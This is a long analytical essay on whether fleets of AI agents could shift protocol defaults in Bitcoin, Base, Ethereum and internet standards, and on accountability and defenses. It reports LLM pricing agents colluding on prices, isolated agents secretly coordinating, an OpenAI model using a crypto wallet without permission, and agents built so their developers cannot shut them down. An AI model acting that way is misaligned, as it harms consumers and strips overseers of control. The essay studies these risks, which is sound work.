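Agreement tends to be higher among models from one company, but the rows are not strictly comparable, since seven setups are less likely to all agree than two. Codex and Claude Code had the same top choice in seven categories, but in six of them that choice was to write custom code. The only named product they agreed on was the monitoring tool Grafana.

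Some of their disagreements matched who owned the tools. Claude Code chose Bun, a JavaScript tool that Anthropic had bought, in 63% of responses, compared with 13% for Codex. Codex chose Statsig, a testing service that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of responses, while Claude Code never chose it. Amplifying cautions that differences in documentation or training data could explain these gaps. The Bun comparison used only 30 responses per agent.

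Models may recommend different tools from the ones agents install. When Fable 5 worked inside a project, it chose GitHub Actions in every identifiable case in that category, but GitHub Actions was the first choice in only 33% of Latent Space's answers, behind CircleCI. The prompts and models differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting on a choice, but it is still a reason to be careful with surveys like the Bitcoin Policy Institute's. The coding studies, too, have sponsors with an interest in the results, since Amplifying sells private benchmarks to software vendors and Armature helps vendors get agents to choose their products.

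Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 1,990 recent pull requests on public GitHub projects and found traces of Claude Code in 16.9% of them. Most pull requests change existing software, where developers have usually chosen the main tools already, so this figure isn't Claude Code's share of new technology choices. When it chooses a payment library, the new software usually gets that library's default settings too. Coding agents could therefore spread a protocol's defaults without spending any money through it.

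### Pricing agents and coordination

Agents may act alike without coordinating. Their choices are merely correlated if a shared cause, such as the same training, leads them to choose similarly without reacting to one another. In tacit coordination, each agent adjusts to what it sees the others do, without exchanging messages. In deliberate coordination, agents communicate and pursue a common plan.

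Economists have studied the difference with simulated sellers. If two sellers both keep prices high, each can gain customers by undercutting the other. High prices are more likely to last if each seller expects its rival to match a price cut closely enough to make it unprofitable.

Fish and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) started much of the work on collusion by language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), their agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes to the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose above that level. The agents also wrote about avoiding price wars, which Fish and colleagues took as evidence that the prospect of retaliation was keeping prices high.

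In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion holds up when sellers differ. Their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and were not given the formula linking prices to sales. Two agents instructed to maximize long-term profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

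Three selling agents reached prices 36% above the competitive level, but four reached only 11% and five only 3%. Thousands of independently owned agents would probably find it even harder to coordinate this way. The result doesn't apply to a fleet with one owner, whose agents have no reason to undercut one another and can all receive the same instruction.

High prices alone don't prove that agents are coordinating, even tacitly. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a simulated market mid-run and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price. Both versions used the same random draws, so any later difference came from the cut. If both sellers had been charging 1.81 and one dropped to 1.63, a rival that matched the cut would charge 1.63 in the next round of the copy but stay at 1.81 in the original.

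Among nine pricing agents that had received no special training or orders to punish, only GPT-5.2 responded to price cuts strongly enough to count as punishment. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller concerned only with current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the other high prices came from simple rules that did not depend on market conditions. Changing the currency unit tenfold, which should not affect a strategic seller, shifted the relative price level in six of seven tests of open models.

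The agents' written responses were also a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs but did not retaliate. This weakens the case for treating an agent's explanation as evidence of its strategy.

Tran and Yu then trained small models against different rivals and paired each with a copy of itself. One model had learned to keep its price high because its training rival copied every cut. Another had learned to match the cuts of a rival that cheated. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned nearly the same profits, roughly 1.5 times the competitive level. Tran and Yu then forced one copy in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the first pair, the cut paid off because the other copy did nothing. In the second, the other copy matched it, and the cut lost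 money in four of nine training runs.

Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look mainly at prices, since customers pay more whatever the cause. The same applies to a protocol, since developers may change a default to suit heavy use even if the users never coordinated. But the cause affects how long the pressure lasts. Agents that share a fixed habit will keep it until someone changes their model or instructions, and newcomers with other habits can freely undercut them. Undercutting would be harder if the agents punished those that deviated.

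Communication doesn't necessarily produce coordination. When Tran and Yu let trading agents send one message per round, 79–84% of the messages proposed acting together, but no agent punished a defector or threatened to. But running agents separately doesn't guarantee that they will act independently. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that many supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another and joined a common effort.

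## What decided the cases, and what an agent fleet would need

Agents that make the same choices can jointly support one rule, but a group's size has been a poor predictor of whether it got the change it wanted. Miners with 84% of Bitcoin's hash power failed to get bigger blocks, while people paying a few cents per transaction got a lower relay fee.

| Rule at stake | Who pressed on it | Could they go around it? | Who bore the cost | Who could change it | Time taken | Did the outcome suit them? |
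|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's minimum relay fee | Low-fee payers and mining pools | Yes, through a few willing nodes | Ordinary nodes | Bitcoin Core's maintainers | 5 weeks to merge | Payers yes, pools less clearly |
| Bitcoin's cap on stored data | Projects that store data, and some developers | Yes, with fake keys or private channels | Ordinary nodes | Bitcoin Core's maintainers | 8 weeks to merge | Yes, though few used the space |
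| Bitcoin's block size, 2017 | Large firms and most miners | Only by splitting the chain | Node operators, had it passed | Miners, exchanges and users together | About 6 months, then canceled | No |
| Bitcoin's data rules (BIP-110) | Operators of small nodes | Only by splitting the chain | Mostly the supporters | Miners, exchanges and users together | Stalled within hours of its deadline | No |
| Base's minimum fee | Trading bots | No | Node operators, data services and other users | Coinbase | 11 weeks from first floor to last | No |
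| Ethereum's gas limit | Campaigners, then developers | No | Node operators | Validators, many of them on default settings | 20 months | Yes |
| Treatment of forged email | Yahoo | Yes, it set its own policy | Mailing lists and their subscribers | Mail providers and list operators | One weekend | Mostly |
| Format of TLS 1.3 | Makers of faulty equipment, unintentionally | No | Browser makers and users | An IETF working group | Within 2017 | Yes |
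| Web transport (QUIC) | Google | Yes, between Chrome and its own servers | Almost nobody | An IETF working group | 8 years | Largely |
| Decryption under TLS 1.3 | Banks | Yes, with older TLS on their own networks | The banks | An IETF working group | 2 years | No |
| Limits on AI crawlers | AI companies' crawlers | Yes, by ignoring robots.txt | Websites | Sites, network companies and the IETF | Unsettled after almost 2 years | Mostly no |

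How long a change took depended more on how many parties had to agree than on how much money was involved. Base logged seven changes to its fee settings between December 4, 2025, and March 25, 2026. Bitcoin's minimum relay fee had previously stayed the same for almost ten years.

### Four conditions and the failures

Four conditions recur in the successful cases: a way around the default, a counterpart who gains by accepting, a loss to others if they don't adapt, and a setting that can change without splitting the network. None of them is enough by itself.

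A workaround for the default lets people act before anyone agrees with them, and when they use it, they show that the demand is real. Low-fee payers had a workaround in 2025, but the bots on Base didn't and ended up with a rule they didn't want. Having a workaround didn't always help, though. The banks' workaround for TLS 1.3 weakened their case because it meant the IETF's refusal hurt nobody else. AI crawlers could ignore robots.txt, and many sites responded by blocking them.

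The counterpart in the relay fee dispute was a miner with unsold block space. Supporters of bigger blocks in 2017 and of BIP-110 in 2026 had no such counterpart, because a miner who followed them could not count on anyone buying the new coins. According to *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026), a miner at Ocean, the pool whose team supported BIP-110, extended the rival chain less than an hour after the split. A willing counterpart is not always necessary, though. Nobody profited from accommodating faulty firewalls, and browser makers did so only because connections were failing.

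Others must also lose something if they refuse to adapt. BIP-110 hurt mainly its own supporters, and The Defiant reported that Ocean would refund roughly 0.3 BTC to miners whose machines had spent about 18 hours on the breakaway chain. Websites that ignored QUIC lost only some speed, which helps explain why Google spent eight years testing it and negotiating a standard.

The outcome also depends on whether the harm comes from refusing the traffic or from the traffic itself. Bitcoin nodes that refused cheap transactions received blocks late, and they could fix this by accepting the transactions. On Base, the harm came from processing the bots' failed attempts, and a higher price reduced it. Other blockchains reacted as Base did. Wang and colleagues note that Aptos raised its minimum fee to reduce spam, while Monad launched with a substantial minimum and charges for the computation a transaction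 reserves, even if it uses less. Those harmed by heavy use tend to make concessions when that is the easiest way to end the harm, and to restrict the use when restricting it is easier. This explains the outcomes on Base and for AI crawlers better than any of the four conditions does.

Sometimes neither response is available, as when rune minting disrupted Bitcoin's block relay in 2026, and the pressure then produces no new rule.

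Both of Bitcoin's clear failures carried the risk of a split. But SegWit and Ethereum's blobs also changed consensus rules, and both succeeded with broad support. This risk seems to mean that more parties must agree, not that change is impossible.

These conditions come from the same few disputes used to test them, so they summarize what happened and may not predict the next case. The sample also leaves out heavy users whose pressure had so little effect that nobody wrote about it.

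### Why a share of total revenue misleads

Fees make up very little of Bitcoin miners' income. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that miners collected 38.69 BTC in fees between November 14 and 27, 2026, equal to 0.61% of the block subsidy. The figure for the previous two-week period was 0.72%. A fleet that paid a fifth of the 38.69 BTC would have supplied about 7.7 BTC, or 0.12% of miners' income. At $60,000 per bitcoin, it would have spent about $36,000 a day, yet losing its business would barely have reduced a pool's income.

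The low-fee payers of 2025 supplied even less. A full block at the new minimum of 0.1 sat/vB pays about 0.03% of the subsidy. The 93,302 transactions below the old minimum that darosior counted in one day probably paid a similarly small share. If they averaged 200 virtual bytes and paid 0.35 sat/vB, their fees came to about 0.07 BTC, or 0.015% of that day's subsidy. At that rate, they would have paid only about 0.11% even if they had filled every block.

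These payments were enough because a miner choosing what to put in a block compares each transaction with the next best use of the space. The gain from including it is

gain = size × (its fee rate − the fee rate of the transaction it displaces).

If the block has room, the transaction displaces nothing and the miner gains the whole fee. A 200-virtual-byte payment at 0.35 sat/vB earns the miner 70 satoshis. In a full block, a payment of the same size at 20 sat/vB might displace one at 19.8 sat/vB. The sender pays 4,000 satoshis, but the miner gains only 40.

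A miner will accept almost any fee when a block has room. Discussing glozow's pull request, the developer sipa suggested that, leaving aside the risk of slower blocks, the lowest worthwhile fee was closer to a billionth of a satoshi per 1,000 virtual bytes than to one satoshi. The same pull request cut the default minimum for mining from 1 sat/vB to 0.001, so a miner on default settings now has little reason to leave out any transaction its node has accepted, unless the block is full.

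The same comparison shows how much a boycott would cost miners. Suppose the fleet that paid a fifth of the November fees stopped using Bitcoin, and other users filled its space at three-quarters of the price it paid. Miners would lose about 1.9 BTC over the period, or 0.03% of the subsidy. A threat to leave is therefore weak when other users are waiting for block space, but when blocks have room, miners would lose everything the fleet paid.

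Developers had earlier looked at the total and found little reason to act. In *Regarding setting a lower minrelaytxfee*, Harding (2022) considered a tenfold cut in the minimum relay fee. If it brought in ten extra blocks' worth of transactions a day, miners would earn another 0.01 BTC a day and users would save 0.09 BTC. Harding thought this benefit "seems small" compared with the work of preventing attacks, and noted that a patch proposed in 2018 had not been adopted. The sums were still small in 2025, but by then miners were accepting the payments.

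Total revenue still matters to miners as a group. Each pool gained by accepting cheap transactions in otherwise empty space, but together the pools showed users that they could pay less. Protos' *Bitcoin’s transaction fees have fallen to a multi-year low* reports that activity barely increased after the pools cut their minimums, and that the main change was a lower fee rate. The Block's *Bitcoin miner fees fall to 12-month low* (2025) put fees at about $300,000 a day in November 2025, against $45 million in subsidies. That is about 3 BTC a day, almost the same as a year later. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the cut, but it shows no sign that cheap transactions increased miners' earnings.

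The pools could have agreed to keep the old minimum. One of them, MARA, seemed to have gone back to 1 sat/vB by mid-August 2025, according to the developer instagibbs. This did not stop the change, because the payers needed only some of the pools.

### What a fleet could do at each layer

A fleet with enough money could put pressure on Bitcoin's relay policy now. If its transactions filled a tenth of every block at 0.5 sat/vB and most nodes refused to relay them, the fleet would spend about $4,300 a day, and nodes would have to request an extra 100–400 kilobytes per block. The average request peaked at about 800 kilobytes in 2025. A well-funded company could afford $4,300 a day, but that is about 12 times the highest estimate of what AI agents now spend through x402.

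The fleet would also need a default that it had reason to change, and developers have already relaxed the two most disputed ones. A plausible candidate is the dust limit, which Harding puts at a few hundred satoshis per output by default. Most x402 payments on Base are under 10 cents, or about 170 satoshis, so agents making such payments directly on Bitcoin would run into this limit. They would probably find it harder to get their default relaxed than the low-fee payers did, because tiny outputs burden nodes permanently and glozow wanted a much longer record of low fees before reconsidering the limit. Most agents would presumably use cheaper networks for these payments instead.

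Operators such as Coinbase can respond fastest, but their response may not favor the fleet. To win better terms, a fleet would have to pay more than it costs to serve and be able to move elsewhere. The trading bots were poor customers by this standard, so Coinbase had little reason to fear losing them. When *There Will Be Spam* (2026) included the fees that bots paid for transactions that changed nothing on the blockchain, the share of profitable bots on Base fell from 82% to 28%, and the speculative bots lost money as a group. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and Öz's suspicion that bots keep a large surplus, although a few can do well while the rest lose money.

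Agents buying useful services could have a stronger position. If millions of x402 users had software set to prefer the cheapest network, for example, a rollup that raised its price could lose them all to a rival within hours, so operators would have reason to compete for them. The fleet would have this power only if its agents shared a preference that sellers could accommodate.

Some rollups let token holders decide. On Arbitrum, they vote through an organization called the ArbitrumDAO. The proposal *AIP* asked them to double the network's minimum fee and to let Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum's software, adjust the network's capacity targets for two years. A fleet could buy tokens and vote on such proposals, but it would then be using formal power rather than steering through economic behavior alone.

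Changing Ethereum's gas limit likewise requires stake. A fleet with 2% of the stake could raise the limit from 45 million to 60 million in about two days if everyone else split exactly evenly, which would give its side 51%. Validators seldom split evenly, because so many follow their software's default, so a fleet would probably gain more by persuading client developers to ship a new default. That would take people who can argue for the change in meetings.

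Validators can't set a minimum base fee by voting, however much stake they hold, because a formula in Ethereum's consensus rules sets the fee. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter* proposes adding a minimum to that formula. It cites a wave of "address poisoning" in January 2026, a scam that relies on victims copying a lookalike address from their transaction history. Agents that flooded Ethereum with cheap transactions might strengthen the case for this proposal, as the bots on Base did for a similar rule. On Ethereum, however, every node operator would need to upgrade.

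Internet standards depend on deployment, so a fleet can influence them without holdings or stake, but it needs control of software that other people rely on. The makers of browsers, crawlers and AI models have that control, as the four companies' opt-out from AI training showed. A fleet that browses through their products mostly adds to the makers' influence.

Coding agents may be the exception, because they write the software that others deploy. If a model update led them to favor one implementation of a protocol, thousands of new projects might adopt its defaults before a working group discussed them. This could already happen, but it would give the agents little power of their own, since the company that trains the model can change which implementation they favor, and developers can overrule them.

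A fleet would probably fail to change a Bitcoin consensus rule. To succeed, it would need nodes that check the rules and receive large payments, coins it could sell quickly, and the support of many unrelated exchanges and holders. Agents that always bought or sold together would count as a single party, however many there were. A fleet could more easily help preserve the existing rules, because Bitcoin stays the same unless a broad group agrees to a change.

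An agent fleet could also split the chain by accident. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* describes how a soft fork that adds a new feature can create a bounty. Users lock coins under the new rule, but nodes that have not upgraded may treat those coins as free for anyone to take. In the paper's example, two deposits of 100 BTC create a bounty of 200 BTC. If most exchanges have not upgraded, someone can claim the coins in a transaction the exchanges accept and pay miners part of the money as a fee. Upgraded nodes reject the block that contains the claim, and the chain splits. Agents that supported the change could enlarge the bounty by rushing to use the feature before the exchanges had upgraded.

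### Whether maintainers can simply refuse

In nearly all of these cases, someone other than the payer makes the final decision. On this view, heavy users supply evidence and money, while maintainers and operators govern. In 2025, glozow kept a minimum relay fee regardless of what miners would accept. In February 2026, utente9382 asked for a minimum below 0.1 sat/vB in *Lower minimum feerate*. The developer maflcko closed the request about 11 hours later, citing the reasons given in 2025. Coinbase also decided for itself how to respond to the bots.

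That is a serious objection to calling a fleet's influence governance. But refusing can have serious drawbacks, and these can grow with the fleet's share. Bitcoin Core contributors acknowledged one, writing that refusing transactions that miners would include "forces users into alternate communication channels", which favor large miners.

A simple calculation shows how the price might rise. A block contained about 2,800 transactions on the day darosior studied. If a fleet sends a share *x* of all transactions and other nodes refuse them, the chance that a block contains at least one is

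1 − (1 − *x*)^2,800.

This is 24% when the fleet sends one transaction in 10,000, and 94% when it sends one in 1,000. If its transactions were spread randomly and the blocks had no other gaps, a very small fleet could therefore delay almost every block by about 115 milliseconds, the time an extra request takes on 0xB10C's machines.

Developers might not notice a fleet that small. Even before the low-fee traffic surged, nodes had to request missing data for 40–50% of blocks. If the fleet used 1% of block space, it would add 10–40 kilobytes of missing data per block, which is close to what nodes already requested in early 2026. At 10% it would add 100–400 kilobytes, which would be much harder to ignore.

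Maintainers can also hold out longer than a business that is losing customers. Slow relay hurts node operators and smaller miners, and unhappy operators have few alternatives to Bitcoin Core. A fleet's growing share of traffic makes refusal harder to sustain only where refusing the traffic is what causes the harm. On Base, accepting the bots' traffic became more of a burden as their share grew, so a larger fleet would have given Coinbase more reason to restrict it.

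Developers are also trying to reduce the drawbacks of refusing transactions. In June, davidgumberg (2026) proposed code in *p2p* that would send each new block along with any transactions the receiving node probably lacks. Bitcoin Core can already receive transactions this way, but it currently sends only the one that pays the miner.

Payers and miners could also move a default without persuading any maintainer if software set it automatically. In the 2025 discussion, Gumberg wondered whether nodes might set the minimum relay fee this way, perhaps from the range of fees in recent blocks, but saw that miners might then accept fees too low to deter attacks. A formula that corrected for this would need the number of nodes, which anyone can inflate with fake ones. Zhao preferred a fixed figure that developers review from time to time, which leaves people to judge whether the payments justify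 a change.

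## Who answers for an agent fleet, and what defences exist

When maintainers judge whether heavy use justifies a new default, they rarely know who is behind that use. A Bitcoin transaction doesn't name the payer, and an x402 payment shows only a wallet address. If the payer is a fleet of AI agents, several parties may have shaped its choices without any of them breaking a rule.

### Four parties behind one payment

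Suppose a company runs 100,000 shopping agents for its customers, built on another company's model, and sets them to prefer one payment network. Sellers gradually stop accepting payments on the other networks, and the operator of one of those networks cuts its fees to win sellers back.

Each customer made only a few of the purchases and probably never saw the network setting. The company running the agents has the most direct control because it chose the network and could change it in a day. The model's developer would share responsibility if the agents' preference came from training, as may have happened when a new version of Claude became much less likely to choose Bitcoin. The facilitator that submits the payments could see the pattern and refuse to submit them, but it did not choose the network.

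Responsibility is easiest to assign when one company fills most of these roles. In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) described an internal OpenAI model that used a wallet without permission in June to pay fees on an Ethereum test network. The tokens had little real-world value, but OpenAI was clearly answerable because it had built and was running the model. Pearson makes a similar point in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* about the July break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform, where OpenAI had both created the model and was using it. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone has fine-tuned a model or merged it with another.

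A fleet can also affect a protocol without doing anything wrong. Suppose 400 people each own an agent that sends one valid Bitcoin payment a day, of a kind that most nodes refuse to relay. Together they send about one in 1,000 transactions, enough to put at least one in 94% of blocks and slow those blocks slightly. If one owner stopped, the share of blocks affected would fall by about 0.04 percentage points. Anyone who sued a single owner would therefore struggle to prove that the owner's payments made a difference. They would also have to show that the owner had breached a duty, and Bitcoin has no terms of service that forbid such payments.

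Blaming the agent does not help either. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI system could break it. Even if agents had legal duties, an ordinary purchase would usually comply with them.

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties an agent's action to a person, from "thick" identification, which separates one agent from another so that penalties affect the right one. To make agents easier to trace, it proposes an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate traceable to its owners.

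Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for automated companies on May 29, 2026. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues object that the bill makes these companies pay for harm their agents cause but creates no registry to help victims find the right company. A registry could let maintainers learn who was behind a fleet, but it would not give anyone a legal claim against a company that had only bought a lot of block space.

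### Agents that nobody can switch off

Responsibility is harder to establish when an agent runs on decentralized infrastructure. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe agents that keep their cryptographic keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Such an agent can rent computers from many independent suppliers and keep its money on a blockchain.

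Everyone who supplies a part of this system has a reason to disclaim responsibility. Cable companies carry encrypted traffic, validators process payments without judging their purpose, and the computer's owner can't see what is running on it. The agent is not a legal person. Hu and Rong conclude that responsibility is spread so widely across these layers that nobody is responsible.

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a responsible party, from an incapacitation gap, where a known party cannot stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program that kept running on Ethereum after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024.

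However, a program can keep running and still lose most of its economic influence, as Tornado Cash did after wallets and other companies cut off access. Validators can also refuse particular transactions. Hu and Rong write that this would violate the protocol's rules, but Ethereum's rules allow it, and such refusals were common after the 2022 sanctions. Even agents that control their own keys may depend on a company, since nearly all x402 payments use USDC, which Circle can freeze.

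Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to survive without human support. Its expected revenue, E[*R*], would have to cover its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(computers) + *C*(transaction fees) + *C*(failed attempts).

The agent would also have to start new copies faster than others shut them down, and adapt when platforms changed their rules. Of the agent's costs, only transaction fees pay for the use of a blockchain, and an agent that barely breaks even has good reason to keep those fees low. Qu and colleagues consider fully independent agents a near-term possibility but acknowledged in April 2026 that none yet existed.

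Spore.fun is one of the closest working systems. Each agent issues its own crypto token, pays for computing from the proceeds and creates offspring if the token's total value reaches $500,000. According to Hu and Rong, even the developers cannot shut the agents down or take their keys.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by May 2025 it was the only survivor, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Developers had to rewrite the launch procedure after trading bots bought up the new tokens, and the agents relied on accounts that the social network X could suspend. At $60,000 per bitcoin and a fee rate of 0.5 sat/vB, $114,000 would buy a tenth of Bitcoin's block space for less than four weeks.

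Truth Terminal, an earlier chatbot with its own X account, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Both systems show that software can attract and hold money, but it came mostly from donors and speculators. Neither had steady income from selling services, which an agent would probably need to put lasting pressure on a protocol.

An agent may also lose its owner simply because the owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that keep running afterwards, much like the immortal savers in CryptoSlate's thought experiment.

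### If institutions needed people less

People could lose influence even if every agent had a known owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them productive. If AI did most of the work, institutions could gradually stop doing what people want, even if no AI system sought power.

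Base shows how this might apply to a protocol. Trading bots used much of its capacity but paid a much smaller share of its fees, so Coinbase had good reason to protect its other customers. If agents paid most of the fees, Coinbase would have more reason to choose fees and settings that suited the agents, and people would have to accept the results or leave.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like this one and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. For protocols, the scenario's clearest weakness is that agents still spend little. People who disliked a protocol's new rules could also keep the old ones on a separate chain, though BIP-110 showed that such a chain is worth little without trading partners.

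Possible remedies include requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value lost by following it.

### The case for treating agents like other users

An agent that spends its owner's money on its owner's instructions is a tool, and any influence it has is ordinary corporate power. Most agents today fit this description. Qu and colleagues note that people launch them, set their goals and pay for their computing, and the Ninth Circuit likewise treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the user's tool. On this view, critics should concentrate on the companies that choose agents' settings. But the view explains less about preferences nobody chose, such as those a model acquires in training.

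Unelected parties have also long held power over protocols. Five or six mining pool operators in effect set aside Bitcoin's minimum relay fee, and Google deployed QUIC years before the IETF standardized it. But miners own specialized machines that would lose most of their value if Bitcoin failed, and Google needs websites to work in Chrome. A fleet that pays per transaction can move to another network the next day, so it has less reason to consider the long-term effects of its use.

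The strongest objection to special rules for agents is that they would make a protocol less neutral. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, borrows the term "credible neutrality" from Vitalik Buterin. A system has this quality if users can trust it to apply fixed rules regardless of anyone's wishes. A Bitcoin node checks a transaction's signature and fee, but not whether a person sent it. If developers gave agents' payments less weight, they would be deciding whose use counts, and they could later do the same to an unpopular business.

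This is a good reason to apply existing rules equally, but it is less helpful for choosing new ones. Developers who change a default in response to paying demand have already chosen to count that demand as evidence, which favors people with money.

### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | Possible benefit | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging for the resources used | Deters wasteful traffic, whoever sends it | Prices out some tiny payments | Spam's share of Base's gas fell from 27% to about 10% |
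| Identity or delegation credentials | Link an agent to a responsible party | Give power to those who issue or check them | Useful to websites; easy to fake in open registries |
| Several independent clients | Keep one team from setting everyone's default | More work, and a risk of incompatible software | Ethereum's teams still adopted a common gas limit |
| Slower, published procedures | Screen out brief bursts of demand | Delay useful changes | Little direct evidence |
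| Disclosure by large operators | Reveals that many apparent users share one setting | Exposes business information | A few voluntary incident reports |
| Competition and financial law | Punishes collusion and fraud | Slow, and limited by national borders | Works better against companies than against running code |

Charging for resources suits an open protocol best because nobody has to know who is paying. Base's fee floor is fairly good evidence that charging reduces waste, although other changes happened at the same time. But a fleet that pays the full cost of its transactions still counts as demand when developers review a default. In Bitcoin, a higher minimum fee would also not compensate the ordinary nodes that relay the traffic.

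A delegation credential is a signed statement of whom an agent represents and what it may do. Websites can require one because they decide whom to serve, and Web Bot Auth would let them check which operator sent a bot. A Bitcoin node that required a credential would achieve little unless nearly all other nodes did too, as with any relay filter. Credentials would also fail to reveal a fleet whose agents share a model but have different owners, because each agent could truthfully name a different person.

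Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who tested five liability doctrines and found that each failed when nobody could identify the agent's developer or deployer. Rajagopalan proposes a system modeled on the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. It would include registration, financial responsibility and a way to suspend an agent. The comparison is useful, but suspending an agent would be much harder than grounding an aircraft because inspectors would have to find every copy of the program.

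Hu and Rong would rather build requirements into the infrastructure that agents use. One of their examples is ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard that holds payment for a job until an evaluator approves the work. It doesn't require anyone to trace the agent's owner. However, the standard binds only agents that use it, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that others could move to more permissive blockchains. They also warn that this approach would give more power to protocol designers and hardware makers, who are often less democratically accountable than regulators.

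Having several independent clients protects a protocol most when a majority decides. If 40% of Ethereum's stake ran a client that raised its default gas limit and everyone else kept the old limit, the limit would not rise. A fleet's supporters would have to persuade several client teams, although those teams already coordinate on defaults. In Bitcoin's relay network, more clients can weaken this protection, because a small minority running permissive software can relay transactions that the main client refuses.

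A published procedure could define the "sustained economic demand" that Bitcoin Core's contributors left vague. For example, developers might consider changing a default only after the transactions it discouraged had filled a tenth of block space for 90 days. Meeting that test at 0.5 sat/vB would cost about $390,000 at $60,000 per bitcoin. That would deter a prankster, but a large company could afford it and would know exactly how much block space to buy. Inscriptions would also have passed the test, since they brought miners substantial fees for ten months before demand faded. A notice period would at least give people time to object. Protests over the data cap, for example, preserved operators' right to choose their own setting.

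Large operators could give maintainers information that blockchain records don't show by disclosing how many agents they run, which networks and currencies the agents prefer by default, and when the operators change the agents' model. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that people should define and record agents' objectives so that responsibility remains traceable. Such records would also help establish whether a company had meant to change a protocol. Disclosure would need to be prompt, though. Grigera Naón's article about the OpenAI wallet incident appeared 16 weeks after it happened, while Bitcoin Core's developers took five weeks to merge the lower relay fee.

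Financial law already forbids many kinds of fraud and market manipulation, so a company that used fake agent payments to promote a token could face charges. Competition law covers less of the problem. The main US rule against collusion requires an agreement between separate parties, so it wouldn't apply to a thousand agents with one owner. It also wouldn't apply to copies of a model that independently favor the same product, because they haven't agreed on anything. Rules against monopolies might apply to a dominant facilitator or model developer, which would probably have more influence than the agents.

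### Identifying agents without identifying everyone

To treat agents differently, a protocol has to distinguish them from people. If unlabeled users got better terms, operators would have a reason to remove their agents' labels. The protocol might then have to require everyone to prove they are human. That would defeat the purpose for people who use Bitcoin because they cannot open a bank account or their government monitors payments. Voluntary labels avoid this problem, but operators need some benefit from using them, such as access to more sellers.

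Almeida and colleagues object to adding more automated systems for identity, registration and licensing every time agents cause a problem. They argue that these systems also leave less room for human decisions, and they want people to lead the audits. Human auditors could examine a company's settings and records, but they could hardly review every payment on a busy network.

Anonymous credentials, like those Rescorla and Barnes proposed for bots, offer a partial compromise, but someone still has to decide who gets them and how many. If credentials were free and unlimited, a fleet could collect thousands. If each cost $10, a company could pay $10,000 for a thousand of them more easily than a poor user could pay for one. Requiring a passport would work better against fleets, but whoever checked the passports would decide who could use the protocol.
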